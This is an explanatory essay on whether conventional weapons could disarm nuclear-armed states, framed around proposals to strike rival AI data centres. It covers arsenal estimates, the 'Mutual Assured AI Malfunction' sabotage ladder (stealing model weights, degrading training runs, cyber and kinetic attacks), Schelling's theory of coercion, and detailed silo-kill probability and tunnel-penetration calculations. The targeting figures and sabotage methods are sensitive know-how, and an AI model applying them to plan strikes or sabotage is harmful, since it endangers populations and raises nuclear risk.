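# Conventional Counterforce and the AI Infrastructure of Nuclear-Armed States

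## What conventional counterforce is and how AI infrastructure came into it

Conventional counterforce is the use of non-nuclear weapons to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons, or the missiles, submarines and aircraft that deliver them. Counterforce means an attack on an opponent's military forces, though nuclear strategists use the word chiefly for attacks on nuclear forces. They contrast it with countervalue, which means attacking or threatening what a state values outside its armed forces, such as its people, cities and industry. Conventional counterforce appeals to some strategists because it could let a state disarm a nuclear-armed rival without being the first to use nuclear weapons.

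A debate about artificial intelligence has given conventional counterforce a new application. Some strategists expect states to consider striking a rival's AI data centres, or the factories that supply their chips, before the rival builds an AI system powerful enough to dominate everyone else. A nuclear-armed rival could respond with a nuclear threat, so planners would also ask whether conventional weapons could destroy its nuclear forces.

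### Disarming an opponent and limiting damage

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb an attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. This depends on how many warheads it could still deliver afterwards, which can be a large number even if the attack mostly succeeds. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that Russia has about 704 warheads loaded on submarine missiles and that 11 of its 13 missile submarines are available at any given time. If an attack destroyed all of Russia's other nuclear forces but missed one available submarine with an average load, Russia would still have about 64 warheads.

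Damage limitation is the more modest aim of destroying some of the opponent's nuclear weapons to reduce the harm they can do. The difference matters when someone claims that conventional counterforce is feasible. Destroying half of an arsenal may be worthwhile for a government already in a nuclear war, but nearly useless for one that wants to bomb a data centre without fear of retaliation.

### The forces an attacker would face

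The United States, Russia and China each keep long-range nuclear weapons on land, at sea and on aircraft, which strategists call a triad. Some intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) stand in silos, hardened underground tubes at fixed positions that satellites can photograph. Others ride on heavy vehicles that can move around outside their garrisons. Missile submarines fire from underwater and depend on staying hidden. Bombers carry bombs and cruise missiles and are exposed while on their airfields.

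The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The rest of each stockpile is in storage and would need some preparation before use.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| ICBM silos | 400 holding missiles | 126 | 343 |
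| Mobile ICBM launchers | none | 198 | 132 |
| Missile submarines (most missiles they can carry) | 14 (280) | 13 (208) | 6 (72) |
| Bombers with a nuclear role | 65 | 60 | 20 |

The American silo figure leaves out about 50 silos that the Air Force keeps empty but usable. The split between Russian silos and mobile launchers comes from adding up the entries in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). The research site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) also lists 198 mobile missiles but only 112 in silos, partly because its author thinks Russia no longer deploys the old R-36M2 heavy missile. The Bulletin table includes 40 of these.

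China's figures are harder to interpret than the others. Its 343 silos include 320 for a newer solid-fuel missile, and the US Defense Department judged in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. Many of the silos may therefore be empty, which would help an attacker only if it knew which ones were empty. China also has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and Kristensen and Korda assess that a third of these launchers have a nuclear role.

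Even the Chinese stockpile figure rests on inference. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) also estimate about 620 warheads, but they could reproduce the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They consider the Pentagon's projection of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 feasible, but note that it appears to extend the 2019 to 2023 growth rate. Earlier American forecasts were too high. In 1999 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have over 460 weapons by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s.

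Arsenals differ in readiness as well as size. Kristensen and Korda estimate that states keep 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. American ICBMs can leave their silos within minutes of an order, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers. An attacker of the United States or Russia would therefore be trying to destroy ICBMs before they could launch, while an attacker of China would have to consider storage sites as well as launchers, and how quickly Chinese crews could join warheads to launchers.

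Any of these totals could change. New START, which capped American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and the official data exchanges under it ended too. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that American submarines carry 20 missiles each, down from 24, because of that treaty. Since the treaty expired, the leaders of the United States, Russia and China have met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Hindustan Times, but a dialogue would not itself limit their forces.

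### Training clusters and the chips in them

Compute means the chips and running time available for training and operating AI models. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it to improve its output. One chip would take far too long, so engineers divide the calculation among many thousands of chips, which continually pass results to one another over very fast links. A group of chips linked this way is called a training cluster. Because the links work best over short distances, the chips are usually in one building or on one campus.

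Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, describe what an AI computing cluster looks like from outside. A cluster may hold more than 100,000 graphics processing units, the type of chip most used for AI. A single rack of them can draw over 100 kilowatts, plus more for cooling, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary server processors. One training run may soon need a gigawatt, enough for a city. Developers are planning campuses on this scale, including a 40,000-acre site in rural Utah with its own gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station. These sites are large, costly, fixed in place and dependent on local supplies of electricity and water.

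A company such as Nvidia designs the chips for a cluster. A factory, usually in Taiwan for the most advanced designs, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, using machines that very few firms know how to build. A packaging plant then joins the processors to stacks of fast memory made by other specialised firms, and other companies mount the finished parts in servers and ship them to the data centre. "Chip supply" covers the factories, packaging plants, memory makers and equipment, along with any stocks of finished chips a country already holds.

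A trained model can run on machines other than those that trained it. Vogt and Kollars estimate that serving users takes about half as much power as a training facility needs. Because the model is a file that can be copied, losing the cluster that trained it does not necessarily mean losing the model.

### The proposal to sabotage rival AI projects

Strikes on data centres entered the strategic debate largely through *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after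 being attacked. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

Their reason for expecting it starts with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state close to building it would threaten its rivals' survival whether it lost control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or kept control and gained power its rivals could not match. Rivals therefore have grounds to act, and to act early, because AI systems that do AI research could speed up the work. Even a tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of development into a year.

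Part of the danger they have in mind is nuclear. They distinguish an advantage that would let a state overpower others while nuclear deterrence survived from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance. Their examples of technology that might overturn it include sensors that expose submarines, AI that pinpoints mobile launchers, and a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. A state might therefore bomb a rival's training cluster for fear that the cluster would one day make the state's second-strike capability worthless.

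Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible acts of sabotage as a ladder:

1. Espionage against AI developers' communications, devices and facilities.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model's weights (the numbers that training has adjusted), secretly degrading training runs, or making chips fail more often.
3. Overt cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that feed them, and the deletion of code.
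4. Kinetic attacks, which physically damage data centres or their power plants.
5. Broader hostilities: a large-scale attack on many data centres, or threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic attacks are probably unnecessary and want states to improve their cyberattacks to avoid them. The upper rungs of the escalation ladder still matter to their argument because a developer might try to protect its project from everything lower on the ladder. They say no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers would still be a danger. To keep the standoff from turning into a wider war, they recommend that states make the ladder clear to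 one another, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. Other strategists dispute whether such threats would deter anyone.

Hendrycks and colleagues also state that MAIM does not displace MAD. It adds a vulnerability to the existing one. The fifth rung of their escalation ladder includes "climbing up existing escalation ladders", which between nuclear powers can end in nuclear war.

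### Hitting compute and hitting nuclear forces

Counterforce damages the weapons a state could use to retaliate now. A strike on compute leaves the state's warheads intact but damages a source of future power, because the state loses some of the AI systems it might have built.

Partial success is worth much more against data centres than against nuclear forces. Destroying half of a rival's training capacity probably slows the rival down, which may be enough for the attacker, but a rival that loses half of its nuclear weapons can still retaliate with the rest. Data centres also stay in one place, while a submarine or mobile launcher may have moved by the time a missile arrives. Evidence that data centres are easy to hit is therefore not evidence that nuclear forces are.

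Yet an attack on compute quickly raises the question of nuclear forces. Suppose one nuclear-armed state destroys another's largest training cluster with conventional missiles. The victim's nuclear arsenal is intact, but it has lost something the attacker thought worth risking war to destroy, and it may well value the cluster as highly. It can threaten nuclear use if the strikes continue. Vogt and Kollars observe that data centres inside large countries such as the United States and China have some protection from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". Borders do not stop missiles, so much of that protection must come from fear of the escalation that an attack on the homeland would cause.

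The attacker could gamble that the victim will not carry out a nuclear threat over a data centre. It could limit itself to espionage and cyberattacks. Or it could use conventional counterforce to try to destroy the victim's nuclear forces, in which case the victim stands to lose its means of retaliation, not just a training cluster. Because the victim will probably put its forces on alert once its data centres come under attack, an attacker that wants to disarm it would have reason to strike both kinds of target together. The victim can anticipate this too, and may mistake a strike meant only for compute for the start of a larger attack.

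A government might strike a rival's compute even if counterforce were impossible, if it judged the rival's nuclear threats empty or the rival's AI project worse than the risk of nuclear retaliation. It might also be able to cut off a rival's chip supply without attacking its territory, because the chips may be made in a third country. Taiwan is central to AI chip production, but an attack there would bring in Taiwan and whoever chose to defend it.

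### The questions to settle

An assessor first has to decide what an attacker would need to take away from a rival. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, distinguished the power to win a war from the power to threaten harm, and a state can lose the first while keeping the second. The assessor then has to ask whether conventional weapons can destroy silos, mobile launchers, submarines in port and bombers when the attacker knows where they are, and whether the attacker can find the ones that move or hide and track them until a weapon arrives. For AI infrastructure, the assessor has to ask what the attacker would need to know about the rival's training clusters and chip supply, and how long the rival would take to replace the compute it lost.

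Strikes on data centres and nuclear bases in recent wars provide some evidence, but it is an open question how far they apply to an attack on a major nuclear power. Another question is whether the attacked state would launch early, disperse its forces, retaliate by conventional means, or take no nuclear action. A third is whether a threat against its AI projects could still deter it if no one can disarm it.

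## Winning a war and threatening one in Schelling's theory

A state that is losing a war may still be able to hurt the winner badly enough to bargain with it. Schelling (1966) built much of his theory of nuclear strategy in *Arms and Influence* on this possibility. If he was right, a conventional counterforce attack has to take away an opponent's ability to inflict such harm as well as its ability to fight.

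Schelling distinguishes a war-winning force, which its owner values for what it can take, hold or destroy in battle, from a war-threatening force, which its owner values for the harm or risk it can still threaten even when the owner is losing. The same missile can serve both purposes. These terms are a later paraphrase. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling's own contrast is between "the power to take and to hold" and "the power to hurt".

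### Brute force and the power to hurt

Brute force gets its result without the opponent's cooperation. A strong enough army can seize a town or disarm a garrison almost regardless of what the defenders want. Coercion depends on the opponent choosing to give something up to avoid pain it otherwise expects to suffer. Schelling points out that the two can look alike from outside. American soldiers used brute force when they hunted down Comanches to exterminate them, and coercion when they raided Comanche villages to make the survivors behave.

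A state has to use brute force for it to succeed, but a threat works best if the state never has to carry it out. The victim has to understand what the threatener wants and believe that giving in will prevent the punishment. There must also be some outcome that both sides prefer to the punishment, because they would have nothing to bargain over if each wanted only the other's suffering.

Armies can cancel each other out, because only one of them can hold a given piece of ground. The power to hurt does not cancel in this way, because two states can both have the power to destroy each other's cities, and the vulnerability of one does not make the other safer.

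A missile strike on a training cluster is brute force, because the rival loses the compute whatever it decides. Threatening such a strike to stop a training run, as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposes, is coercion. So is the nuclear threat the rival might make in reply. Counterforce against the rival's arsenal would be brute force again, meant to remove the rival's means of coercion.

### Hurting an enemy before defeating it

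In the two world wars, armies shielded the people behind them. The Germans could not do what they pleased to French civilians until they had broken through the Allied lines. Bombers and rockets could reach past the front, but in Europe they carried too little explosive to decide the war by terror alone. Schelling therefore calls victory in the field "the price of admission" to hurting civilians at will, and the loser suffered most after its defeat.

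Nuclear weapons changed that order. Schelling thinks their main novelty is speed and the ability to do the damage while the opponent's army is still undefeated, rather than the amount of killing they make possible. By August 1945 the United States could probably have exterminated the population of Japan with conventional bombing, blockade and invasion, given enough time and persistence. With nuclear weapons, a state can hurt an enemy it has not beaten, or even one it is losing to, so military victory, in Schelling's words, "is no assurance against being terribly hurt".

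Schelling then makes an exception that matters for counterforce. If a surprise attack can destroy a state's nuclear weapons, or the vehicles that carry them, that state may never get to use its power to hurt. He compares this to two gunfighters in a Western town, who can each kill the other, though perhaps only the slower one will die. His theory therefore doesn't settle whether an arsenal is safe, and his argument wouldn't apply to an attacker who could destroy all of it.

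In 1962 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed that even in a general nuclear war the United States should aim at Soviet forces and spare Soviet cities, to give Moscow a reason to spare American ones. Schelling discusses the proposal in the fifth chapter, which Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026) excerpts. He insists that attacking weapons and sparing cities are separate ideas. A state attacks weapons to stop the enemy from firing them, and spares cities because a living city is a hostage, which loses its value once it is destroyed. If both sides still have enough weapons to destroy each other after the counterforce exchange, the exchange was "merely a preliminary". Using conventional warheads for that exchange would spare many lives but leave the two sides facing the same bargaining afterwards.

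### Threats that leave something to chance

When two states can destroy each other, carrying out a nuclear threat would be suicidal, so the opponent may not believe it. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, answers that a state can threaten to create a risk of war that neither side fully controls, instead of threatening certain war.

Schelling's simplest illustration is two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe him. If he starts rocking the boat, the other has good reason to row, because the boat may tip over without anyone deciding to tip it. In a crisis, a false alarm, a panicking officer, a mechanical fault, or one government's misreading of another's intentions might likewise start a war that nobody chose. All of these are more likely when both sides have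 their forces on alert.

Schelling also imagines a box with a roulette wheel that spins each day. If the wheel lands on one particular number, the box starts a total war. The threatener sets it going and shows the opponent that only compliance will stop it. A small daily chance is better than a large one because the opponent needs time to give in before the box goes off. A 1% chance of disaster each week, a figure he uses elsewhere, adds up to nearly 10% over ten weeks and about 41% over a year. Getting through the first month does little to show that the threat is safe.

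Schelling thinks that the side in danger of losing a limited conventional war may want the risk of all-out war to stay moderate but above zero, contrary to the usual advice to keep a limited war limited, because that risk might persuade the winning side to stop. The losing side can raise the risk by enlarging the area of fighting, introducing new weapons, or adopting a more menacing nuclear posture, but simply announcing that the risk has gone up achieves nothing.

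Schelling describes such confrontations as "a contest of nerve and risk-taking". The state that accepts more risk can prevail over one with larger forces. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, he gives the example of Hungary in 1956. Western governments did not think the Soviet Union was the stronger side, but it deterred them from intervening because what they stood to gain was not worth the risk to them.

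In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls this a shift from the balance of power to the "balance of nerves". He attributes the view to Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis, and applies it to present-day Russia. The American economy is about 15 times larger than Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, but Russia can still raise the risk of nuclear war when it cares enough about an issue.

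### What a disarming strike has to achieve

An attacker planning a disarming strike therefore has to judge whether the surviving weapons could still inflict unacceptable harm or create a risk of it, and how confident it can be in that judgment before it strikes. Schelling remarks that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10% chance of surviving.

Schelling supposes that a state needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate effectively, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the state starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs slightly more than 200 to get the survivors below 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker must fire two at each, or more than 800 in total. If it starts with 800, the attacker must fire three at each, or more than 2,400. Quadrupling the defender's missiles therefore multiplies the number the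 attacker needs by about twelve. Schelling drew the awkward conclusion that a limit on missile numbers may be more stabilising if it is set high.

In a footnote to the example, Schelling says that the attacker either fires everything at once or cannot see which targets it has already hit. If it could see, it would not fire again at destroyed targets, and reducing 800 missiles to 100 would take about 1,400 shots on average. However, the defender would have time to launch between salvos, so the attacker would save missiles only if the defender waited.

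Conventional counterforce against an arsenal of today's size requires a stricter version of the calculation. This example uses 300 launchers, slightly fewer than the 324 silos and mobile launchers that Kristensen and Korda estimate for Russia. The attack has a chance *p* of finding and destroying any one launcher, and we assume for now that the outcomes are independent. The expected number of survivors is then 300 × (1 − *p*), and the chance that none survives is *p*³⁰⁰.

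If *p* is 95%, the attacker should expect 15 launchers to survive, and its chance of destroying all of them is about one in five million. If *p* is 99%, the expected number of survivors falls to 3, but the chance of destroying all the launchers is only about 5%, and the chance that five or more survive is 18%. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs *p* to be about 99.96%, or one failure in roughly 2,850 attempts.

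Firing more weapons at each launcher helps, within limits. If one weapon has a 90% chance of destroying a launcher at a known position, two have a 99% chance and four have a 99.99% chance. With 1,200 weapons, or four per launcher, the attacker would have about a 97% chance of destroying all 300 launchers. But this assumes that the attacker knows where every launcher is. If it has only a 99% chance of locating each one, no number of weapons can raise *p* above 99%.

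The threshold need not be zero, because an attacker might accept a few surviving missiles. Schelling's figure of 100 was only an illustration, and a government deciding whether to bomb a data centre would presumably tolerate far fewer. It would also have to count warheads, because a launcher may carry several. If three surviving missiles carry four warheads each, the attacker still faces twelve. Missing a single submarine would be worse, since a Russian one carries about 64 warheads on average, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a submarine could carry as many as 200.

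### When failures share a cause

Real failures are rarely independent. The same decoy may fool every sensor of one type, or a fault in a guidance system may affect every missile that uses it. A warning that reaches one base in time may then spread to all the others.

Suppose that nine attacks out of ten destroy all 300 launchers, while in the tenth a shared fault lets 30 survive. On average, 3 launchers again survive, so the success rate per launcher is still 99%. But the chance of destroying every launcher is now 90%, compared with 5% when failures are independent. Correlation makes complete success far more likely, but a failed attack leaves 30 launchers instead of a handful.

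A calculation that assumes independent failures can therefore understate the chance of a perfect strike. Someone who claims that a perfect strike is possible may be assuming correlated failures without saying so, and then has to show that the shared fault is unlikely. Extra weapons will not fix that fault, because a second missile aimed at a decoy is as useless as the first. If there is a 10% chance that the attacker's picture of the arsenal is wrong in some general way, the attacker has at most a 90% chance of disarming its opponent, however good its missiles are.

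A government might learn from peacetime tests how often a missile misses, but it would learn much less about a mistake that would appear only in a real attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared on 80,000 Hours with Winter-Levy, asked whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. If one system supplied every location, an error in it could make the whole attack fail.

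Keeping several kinds of nuclear force protects a defender against this sort of correlation. A fault that ruins an attack on submarines may not affect an attack on silos, and the attacker needs both to succeed. If the attacker had a 90% chance of eliminating each of three forces, and those chances were independent, it would have about a 73% chance of eliminating all three.

### Whether a smaller arsenal makes a weaker threat

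Defenders of counterforce can accept this arithmetic and still argue that an attacker does not have to destroy everything, because a very successful strike would leave it facing a weaker threat than before.

Their case is partly about credibility. A state with 3 missiles left, facing an attacker that still has its whole nuclear arsenal, knows that firing them would bring far heavier retaliation. It may prefer to keep them and negotiate. The attacker may expect this, and may be right.

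Missile defence could also help the attacker, since a first strike can be less thorough if the attacker's defence is stronger, according to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. In the earlier case of 300 launchers, with *p* at 99% and independent failures, the chance that nothing gets through is 5%. Adding interceptors with an independent 80% chance of stopping each warhead raises it to about 55% if every launcher carries one warhead, but only to about 17% if every launcher carries four. Schelling called an even chance of saving Chicago from one large bomb "a discouraging prospect", and the better of these figures is close to that. He was far more hopeful about defending missiles and bombers than cities, because defending a retaliatory force succeeds if a good fraction of it survives.

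AI Frontiers also argues that the requirements for a successful first strike have so far been too expensive to meet, not physically impossible. It recommends looking at the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to neutralise each weapon the other adds. In the example above, the attacker had to buy four more missiles for every new launcher, and it would spend even more if it also needed sensors to find the launcher and interceptors in case its missiles missed. A large enough technical lead could lower these costs, so the present expense does not guarantee lasting protection against a first strike.

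The most ambitious argument for partial disarmament concerns resolve. Suppose a leader values winning a dispute at *V* and expects a much larger loss, *L*, from a nuclear war. It makes sense to stand firm as long as the risk of war is below roughly *V*/*L*. If counterforce and missile defence would halve *L*, the leader can tolerate twice the risk, say 2% instead of 1%, which might be enough to win a contest of nerves. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig has defended a theory of this kind, in which nuclear superiority gives a state an advantage in brinkmanship. If the theory is right, damage limitation would have coercive value even if it came nowhere near disarming an adversary.

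In the reply associated with Jervis, the crisis is still a contest of nerves, but an advantage in weapons does little to decide it. Losses do not fall in proportion to warheads. Going from 300 surviving launchers to 15 removes 95% of the force, but 15 warheads on 15 large cities would still be a catastrophe beyond anything either government was fighting over. A leader who thinks losing five cities is intolerable will be little more willing to risk war after learning that it will not be fifty. The strike lowers the attacker's *L* in the simple formula, but it also raises the victim's *V*, because a government that has just seen most of its deterrent destroyed may conclude that its survival is in question and accept risks it would never have run over a data centre.

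McGinnis-Welsh, a US Air Force major, sides with this reply in *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory*. He finds fatal flaws in Kroenig's theory, stresses the importance of secure second-strike forces, and wants the United States to put credible deterrence ahead of trying to compel its opponents.

History does not settle the dispute, because no nuclear-armed state has ever had to bargain after an enemy destroyed most of its nuclear force. Russia's ability to resist American pressure shows that economic and conventional superiority do not win a contest of nerves, but Russia has a full arsenal. The Soviet Union in 1956 had not recently lost most of its weapons to an attack either. Both sides are therefore relying on their expectations of how frightened leaders would weigh very large losses.

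Schelling's account of risk does show how a small force can make a believable threat. He imagines a European country with a small arsenal that orders the Soviet Union out of Hungary. Moscow ignores the demand because the country would be committing suicide if it carried out its threat. The country then sends one missile a day over Soviet territory, each with a random device that might set off its warhead. It never has to choose total war and only has to keep sending missiles. A state with 3 missiles could not do this for long, and a good missile defence might stop them all, so the example also gives Kroenig's side some support. But it does show that a weak state can frighten a strong one without claiming to be ready for suicide.

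Partial success may also make nuclear use more likely. In the chapter that Isegoria excerpts, Schelling warns that a state whose power to hurt is shrinking may rush to fire before it loses the rest. He sets out two extreme cases. If the enemy is certain to fire everything as fast as it can, the attacker should destroy as many weapons as possible at once. If the enemy would prefer to pause and negotiate, but would fire its weapons rather than lose them, attacking them would "pull the trigger". An attacker will not know for certain which enemy it faces, but a state considering strikes on a rival's data centres is probably closer to the second case, because the rival has not fired anything and may never have meant to.

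Similar pressure can build before anyone attacks. Schelling distinguishes weapons suited to retaliation from weapons that lose most of their use once the other side has fired. A conventional missile built to destroy nuclear launchers is closer to the second type because it is of little use against an empty silo. If a state owns many such missiles, its opponent has reason to think it may intend to strike first, and therefore to act quickly on an ambiguous warning. Schelling thought that a state could be safer if its enemy's retaliatory force was secure, and he suggested that the US Navy should search as hard as it could for a way to detect submarines while hoping that none existed.

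## Can conventional weapons destroy nuclear launchers?

Russian officials have worried since at least 1999 that American precision weapons could threaten their missile silos, and since 2011 they have insisted that any new arms treaty cover such weapons. Few calculations of this threat have been published. The most detailed one for silos, Snyder's *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* (2024), finds that an American cruise missile would usually destroy the silo it was fired at. Zhao's *Conventional Counterforce Strike* (2011) finds that most of China's shorter-range nuclear forces would survive a conventional attack. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Snyder studies silos, which open at the surface, while many of the missiles Zhao studies sit in tunnels under mountains.

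### The chance that one weapon destroys its target

Both of them use the single-shot kill probability (SSKP), the chance that one weapon destroys its target. It depends on two distances. The lethal radius (LR) is the farthest from the target that the weapon can explode and still destroy it. The circular error probable (CEP) is the radius of the circle around the target within which half the shots land. The formula is:

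SSKP = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

It follows from assuming that shots scatter around the target in a two-dimensional bell curve. The share landing beyond a given distance then falls exponentially with the square of that distance, and by definition half land beyond the CEP.

As a hypothetical example, a weapon whose lethal radius equals its CEP has a 50% chance of destroying its target. If the lethal radius is twice the CEP, the chance is about 94%, and two such weapons together have a 99.6% chance. If two were fired at each of 300 silos, about one silo would still be expected to survive.

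Improving accuracy is a more efficient way to raise the ratio of lethal radius to CEP than adding explosive. Halving the CEP has the same effect as doubling the lethal radius, but against a target that blast destroys, doubling the lethal radius takes eight times as much explosive. Conventional warheads produce small explosions, so they could only threaten silos once missiles could land within a few metres of them.

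### Snyder's calculation for silos

Analysts of nuclear war usually ask how much overpressure a silo can withstand. Overpressure is the rise in air pressure as a blast wave passes, measured in pounds per square inch (psi). Snyder considers silos rated at 1,000 to 2,000 psi. This method works well enough for nuclear weapons, but Snyder gives two reasons why it fails for conventional ones. Very close to a conventional explosion, where the pressure might be high enough, the measurements are too uncertain to rely on. The pressure also lasts much less time, so the same peak gives the silo a smaller total push. Even among nuclear weapons, a silo that a one-megaton explosion would destroy at 1,000 psi might survive a half-megaton explosion with the same peak, because the pressure doesn't last as long.

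Snyder therefore considers how a nuclear attack destroys a missile in its silo. The missile hangs in a cage with shock absorbers. The blast wave presses on the ground, the ground jolts the silo, and the missile hits the cage and breaks apart. A conventional warhead that penetrates the soil before it explodes can jolt the ground directly.

Snyder cannot calculate how much shaking a missile can take because too little is public about its shock absorbers. Instead, he calculates how violently the ground would move in a nuclear attack just strong enough to destroy the missile, then finds how close a buried conventional explosion must be to produce equally violent motion. He measures this violence as the square root of the product of peak acceleration and peak displacement, averaged along the depth of the silo, a measure he takes from a simple model of a missile on a spring. He then adds the silo's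 radius to the explosion's distance to get the lethal radius.

He applies this to two American cruise missiles, the sea-launched Tomahawk and the air-launched Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile (JASSM). Against a 1,500 psi silo, which he believes is the hardest that Russia or China has, the lethal radius is about 8.9 metres for the Tomahawk and 5.7 metres for the JASSM. (The article prints 5.61 metres, but its figure of 18.84 feet converts to 5.74, and only that value reproduces the article's kill probability for the missile.) The journal has since corrected errors in the article online, and the table shows the corrected results alongside Snyder's figures for two American nuclear warheads.

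| Weapon and assumptions | Russian or Chinese silo (1,500 psi) | US silo (2,000 psi) |
|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk, CEP 3 m | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| JASSM, CEP 3 m | 92.1% | 74.1% |
| Tomahawk, pessimistic case, CEP 4 m | 80% | 59% |
| JASSM, pessimistic case, CEP 4 m | 59% | 35% |
| Minuteman III warhead, 300 kilotons | 96% | 92% |
| Trident warhead, 90 kilotons | 89% | 84% |

Snyder describes the kill probabilities for conventional missiles as "typically well above 90%". That is fair for the Tomahawk under his main assumptions, but the JASSM reaches that level against an American silo only if its CEP is 2 metres. The Tomahawk's accuracy more than makes up for its lethal radius being smaller than Trident's. Snyder gives Trident's 90-kiloton warhead a CEP of 90 metres, and its 89% kill probability implies a lethal radius of roughly 160 metres. The Tomahawk's lethal radius is about one-eighteenth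 of that, but its CEP is one-thirtieth of Trident's.

In the pessimistic case, Snyder assumes that the silo moves only half as fast as the ground around it, that it can survive more shaking than he thinks likely, and that the CEP is 4 metres. The larger CEP accounts for most of the fall, since returning it to 3 metres while keeping the other two assumptions raises the figures against Russian and Chinese silos to 94% for the Tomahawk and 80% for the JASSM.

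Snyder takes the 3-metre figure from the US government's general claim that its precision-guided munitions are more accurate than that. Zhao used about 5 metres for the Tomahawk in 2011, which would lower Snyder's 99.8% to 89%. Jamming could lower it much further. Zhao assumes most precision weapons become about five times less accurate without GPS, and a Tomahawk with a CEP of 15 metres would have only about a 22% chance of destroying Snyder's silo. However, the US Navy says it can plan missions in which the newest Tomahawks navigate by matching terrain instead of using GPS. Snyder thinks these missiles might stay within 3 metres but says this is not clear.

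The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows exactly where the silo is and that shots scatter randomly around it. If the coordinates were 10 metres off, a Tomahawk with a 3-metre CEP would have about a 29% chance of success. An attacker could probably avoid this mistake with fixed silos, but Zhao points out that guidance systems also have systematic errors, whose size is secret.

Part of Snyder's model of nuclear ground motion comes from a 1957 test in Nevada. He wants a detailed computer simulation to confirm that a silo responds to a brief conventional jolt as he assumes, though he suspects that his main estimate is too low rather than too high. The silo's owner could also add shielding or soil to slow a missile before it penetrates. In 2015, several writers in a Russian military journal dismissed the threat from cruise missiles as illusory because a missile with 3-metre accuracy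 could not count on hitting the silo cover. Snyder agrees that direct hits on the cover are not yet a reliable way to destroy a silo, but the mechanism he proposes works over an area about eight times as large as the cover.

All this makes a good case that a silo built to survive nuclear near misses is not automatically safe from conventional warheads, but it is much weaker support for the 99.8% figure. That figure applies only to a missile that arrives, and Snyder leaves out air defence because too much depends on how a war unfolds. If malfunctions and defences stopped one missile in ten, no improvement in accuracy could raise the chance of destroying a silo above 90% per shot.

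### Tunnels, mobile launchers, submarines in port and bombers

Zhao considers a war over Taiwan that China is losing, in which Washington believes that China is about to use nuclear weapons against American forces in the region. He argues that the United States would be more likely to attack China's tactical nuclear weapons than its ICBMs. He calls the tactical weapons "theatre forces", meaning that they cannot reach the continental United States. China would hold its ICBMs back for an all-out nuclear war, so an American strike meant to protect American forces in the region would target the shorter-range weapons.

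This reasoning fits a strike on data centres less well. An attacker that bombs training clusters on a rival's mainland would fear for its own cities, so it would also want to destroy the rival's long-range missiles. China's forces have also changed since Zhao counted only a handful of ICBMs in silos, because China has built three new silo fields. His analysis of what each kind of weapon can do is less dated than his choice of targets.

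China has spent decades digging tunnels for its missiles, reportedly more than 5,000 kilometres of them, typically hundreds of metres down in hard rock such as granite. By Zhao's figures, conventional bombs can destroy tunnels only down to about 45 metres. Even the hardest steel breaks up if it hits the ground much faster than about 1 kilometre per second, which limits a typical penetrating bomb to about 10 metres of reinforced concrete. The explosion then destroys tunnels within another 25 metres of granite at most, or about 35 for the Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a 13.6-tonne bomb that was still in development when Zhao wrote. Adding explosive helps little because the range of destruction grows only with the cube root of the yield. Zhao estimates that even a one-megaton nuclear weapon exploding just below the surface would destroy tunnels only down to about 180 metres.

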